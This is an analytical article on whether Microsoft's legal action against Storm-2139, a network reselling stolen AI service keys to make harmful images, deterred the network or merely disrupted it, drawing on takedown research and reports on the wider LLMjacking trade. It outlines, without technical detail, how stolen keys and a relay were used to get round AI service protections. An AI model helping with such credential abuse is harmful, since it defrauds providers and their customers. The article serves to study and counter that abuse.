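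Disruption makes an operation harder to run, whether or not the people running it are afraid, while deterrence leads people who could carry on to stop because they fear the consequences. A seller who stops only because the stolen keys no longer work may start again with new ones. Deterrence can affect the people Microsoft sued or others who might do the same. Microsoft's phrase "among its members" refers only to the network, but elsewhere in the update the company said it wanted to deter others too. Displacement can also occur, with the abuse continuing after customers move to a different seller or a seller moves to a new address.

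To conclude from the reaction that its legal action deterred members, Microsoft has to assume that members wrote the posts and emails, that the legal action prompted them, and that people who react this way are less likely to offend again. The legal action almost certainly prompted them, since people were discussing the lawsuit and writing to the lawyers who had filed it. Whether members wrote them is much less clear. Even if they did, Microsoft has given no evidence that people who react this way stop offending.

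### What the seizure disrupted

The network lost aitism.net and, Microsoft believes, some revenue. But by Microsoft's account, the abuse described in the lawsuit had stopped about three months before the seizure, when Microsoft replaced the stolen keys, so the seizure can't have ended it. The seizure could still have made the abuse harder to restart, and could have interfered with the abuse of other companies' AI services, which Microsoft says the network also targeted.

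According to the amended complaint, users got the image program from a page on a different domain and could run it without a web server, so seizing aitism.net did not remove the copies they already had. But they still needed a relay and working keys to make images.

The reported cleanup after the seizure is better evidence of disruption. The Hacker News' *AI for Harmful Content Creation* (2025) reported that the defendants tried to delete web pages, the code repository for the image program and parts of the relay system, and quoted the allegation that they wanted to "cover their tracks". teiss also reported attempts to erase traces. If this is right, the defendants took apart some of their own operation, and the seizure disrupted more than one website. But Microsoft did not repeat the allegation in its amended complaint, and it isn't clear who removed the repository. TechRadar's *Microsoft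 claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* credited the lawsuit with getting it pulled, which could mean that the hosting company took it down.

The deletions are also the best evidence that someone was frightened. People usually destroy evidence because they think an investigator may look for it. But they may fear the consequences of what they have already done and still plan to do more. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police seizures of DDoS-for-hire services, websites that let customers pay to flood a target with internet traffic, in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Many operators erased their logs for safety and then promptly tried to reopen.

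### Distrust, defiance and continued selling

If members really did blame one another, their distrust was useful to Microsoft, because sellers depend on other people for tools and keys, and anyone who talks to Microsoft puts the rest at risk. British police have tried to create this kind of distrust. Vu and colleagues describe how the National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake DDoS-for-hire sites that displayed warnings to people who registered, partly to make customers doubt the real ones. But someone who no longer trusts their partners can find new ones or work alone.

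The posts about Microsoft's lawyers are harder to explain as deterrence. Someone afraid of being identified has little to gain from provoking the people trying to identify them. The posters may have been defiant, or confident that no one could reach them. Frightened people also lash out, so the posts don't rule out fear. But Microsoft could have claimed deterrence with more reason if the channels had gone quiet. If both uproar and silence count as signs of deterrence, the reaction is weak evidence either way.

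One of the emails Microsoft published is evidence against its claim. According to the Discord tip, "drago" and "asakuri" were still selling access after the lawsuit became public. If that is right and both belonged to Storm-2139, as Microsoft says, members were still doing so after the seizure. If they were a separate group, as the tip's writer thought, the lawsuit had not yet deterred some of the others Microsoft wanted to reach. The tip could be false, and the sellers may have stopped later, when Microsoft named them. But Microsoft made its claim about deterrence on the day it named them, before it could have seen the effect.

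In the amended complaint, Microsoft called the defendants a "continuing threat" who "would likely resume their attacks" if they got more stolen credentials. People who would resume as soon as they could are not deterred. Microsoft had reasons to stress the threat in the complaint, where it helped the racketeering claim and the request for a permanent injunction, and to announce a success in a blog post. The two statements are compatible if the success was disruption, because people can lack stolen credentials and still want to use them, but they are very hard to reconcile if it was deterrence.

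### What happened after similar actions

In an earlier case, in December 2023, Microsoft seized websites belonging to Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft reports in *Bold action against fraud* that sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%, which it says closely matches the share of sign-ups that it or its partners later identified as abusive. If both figures are right, nearly all the abusive sign-ups stopped at once and no other seller immediately took over.

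The drop is much better evidence than a few screenshots, but it is a simple before-and-after comparison. Microsoft doesn't say how long the drop lasted or give the underlying counts. It was also working with the security company Arkose Labs to find and disable fraudulent accounts, so the seizure may not have caused the whole drop.

The group later launched a new site with new instructional videos, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit the following July. Sean Farrell, a lawyer at the DCU, said that the group's activity had fallen to "almost zero for quite some time", which he took as a sign of "real deterrence". It sounds more like disruption, because the group came back even after Microsoft had publicly identified three people behind it. When it announced the first action, Microsoft had said it was "sending a strong message" to people who sell fraudulent accounts, but this group evidently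 did not heed it. Other sellers may have taken it more seriously, though Microsoft gives no figures for them.

The study of DDoS-for-hire services, presented at the peer-reviewed USENIX Security conference, is more rigorous. Vu and colleagues examined two waves of seizures by police in several countries. They used four sets of attack records: two from networks of decoy servers, one from the security company NETSCOUT, and one from the services' own published totals. For each set, they modelled weekly attacks, allowing for the existing trend and the time of year, and tested whether the seizures changed the number. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, so they had no obvious reason to play down its effects.

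| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Even the estimated drop after the first wave may be too large, because attacks often decline around Christmas. But the seizures did hurt individual services. Twenty-three of the 48 never came back, and the rest returned on new sites that drew 80–90% less traffic than their old ones. The number of attacks still recovered, and Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new services or switched to other methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized site visited more than one, so many customers already knew of other services.

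Like Microsoft, the researchers also read forum posts and chat messages. They found that forum users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, and that some operators wanted to leave the business. This is stronger evidence of deterrence than anything Microsoft has published about Storm-2139. Yet the total number of attacks recovered within weeks. So even if the people in Storm-2139's channels were terrified, we couldn't conclude that there was less abuse overall.

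The comparison is imperfect. The police seized dozens of sites and arrested several people, whereas Microsoft seized one domain in a civil case, so its effect might be smaller. But Microsoft also controls the service the network was abusing, so it can cancel a stolen key, while the victim of a DDoS attack can't cancel the attacker's subscription. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary of their work on Light Blue Touchpaper, proposes a more modest aim for takedowns, which is making sure the market "never feels stable again". Microsoft can claim some success by that standard, though it conceded in the February update that "no disruption is complete in one day".

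A cheaper campaign produced clearer evidence of deterrence. Vu and colleagues recount that from December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in Britain that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The advertisements did not take any service offline, so disruption can't explain the difference. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped.

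People accused of cybercrime occasionally respond to a civil lawsuit in court. In December 2021, Google obtained a temporary restraining order against the alleged operators of a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled remotely. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, the two named defendants in *Google v. Starovikov* did not respond at first, so the court clerk entered a default. They then appeared and argued that Google had not served them with the papers, that the court lacked jurisdiction and that they had good defences. The judge set the default aside and let the case go ahead.

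The defendants then refused to sit for depositions and said that a former employer had the relevant devices. The judge found that they had intentionally withheld information, partly to "further profit off of the criminal scheme". She entered a default judgment against them and ruled that Google could recover its reasonable expenses and legal fees. She concluded that the defendants were using the lawsuit to protect their profits, even though hiring a lawyer and answering a complaint looks far more law-abiding than posting photographs of the other side's lawyers. How people respond to being sued is therefore a poor guide to whether they have stopped the activity that led to the lawsuit.

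### The trade in stolen AI access since the lawsuit

The theft and resale of AI access, often called "LLMjacking", began before Microsoft's lawsuit and continued after it. The Hacker News noted that the security company Sysdig had described such a campaign in May 2024. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* reported that thefts were costing victims hundreds of thousands of dollars and that underground markets were targeting AI credentials. According to the summary of Google's figures in *LLMjacking* (David, 2026), some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some reached $1 million in total. One seller offered unlimited access for about $60 a month, and Google believes the seller used stolen keys to provide it.

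Other reports describe the same trade. Pillar Security documented a campaign in which criminals found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and resold the access, a supply chain much like the one Microsoft attributes to Storm-2139. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that criminals were using stolen keys to power an automated hacking tool sold on forums. Credentials to steal are also plentiful. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. It found thousands of login sessions that still worked.

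*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in discounted AI access that breaks providers' terms. That access isn't necessarily stolen, because a reseller can break those terms with an account it pays for. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access, 93% of them created in 2026. It excluded routes that rely solely on paid subscriptions or developer keys, so its figures can't show whether key theft rose or fell.

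Microsoft clearly did not deter everyone. It may still have deterred some people. AI access became more valuable to steal as more businesses paid for it, so the trade might have grown even faster without the lawsuit. There appears to be no public report that the people Microsoft sued were behind any of these later operations. They may have quit, changed aliases or gone unnoticed.

### What data would settle the question

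Microsoft could test the disruption claim by using its own records to count weekly requests made with stolen keys, from well before July 2024 until at least a year after the seizure. If the counts fell to almost nothing in September and stayed there, replacing the keys caused most of the disruption. If they had started to rise again by December and then dropped, the seizure contributed too. Microsoft also redirected traffic from aitism.net to its own server, so it should know how many people kept trying to reach the site and for how long. Vu and colleagues used this kind of data to follow customers from one seized service to another.

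If thefts from Microsoft's customers fell while thefts from customers of Google, Amazon and other AI providers rose, sellers had probably moved to those providers. If thefts fell only at Microsoft and stayed level elsewhere, the lawsuit might have deterred people from targeting Microsoft, though better security could have the same effect. Researchers would need to know when each company changed its defences to distinguish deterrence from better security.

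It is harder to tell whether Microsoft deterred the defendants themselves, because they were deterred only if they could have offended again and chose not to. Investigators would need to know whether the same people could still get working keys, and whether their tools or aliases reappeared. Researchers could also count how many people in the chat channels talked about quitting and how many just asked where else to buy access, if Microsoft gave them a complete archive from before and after the seizure.
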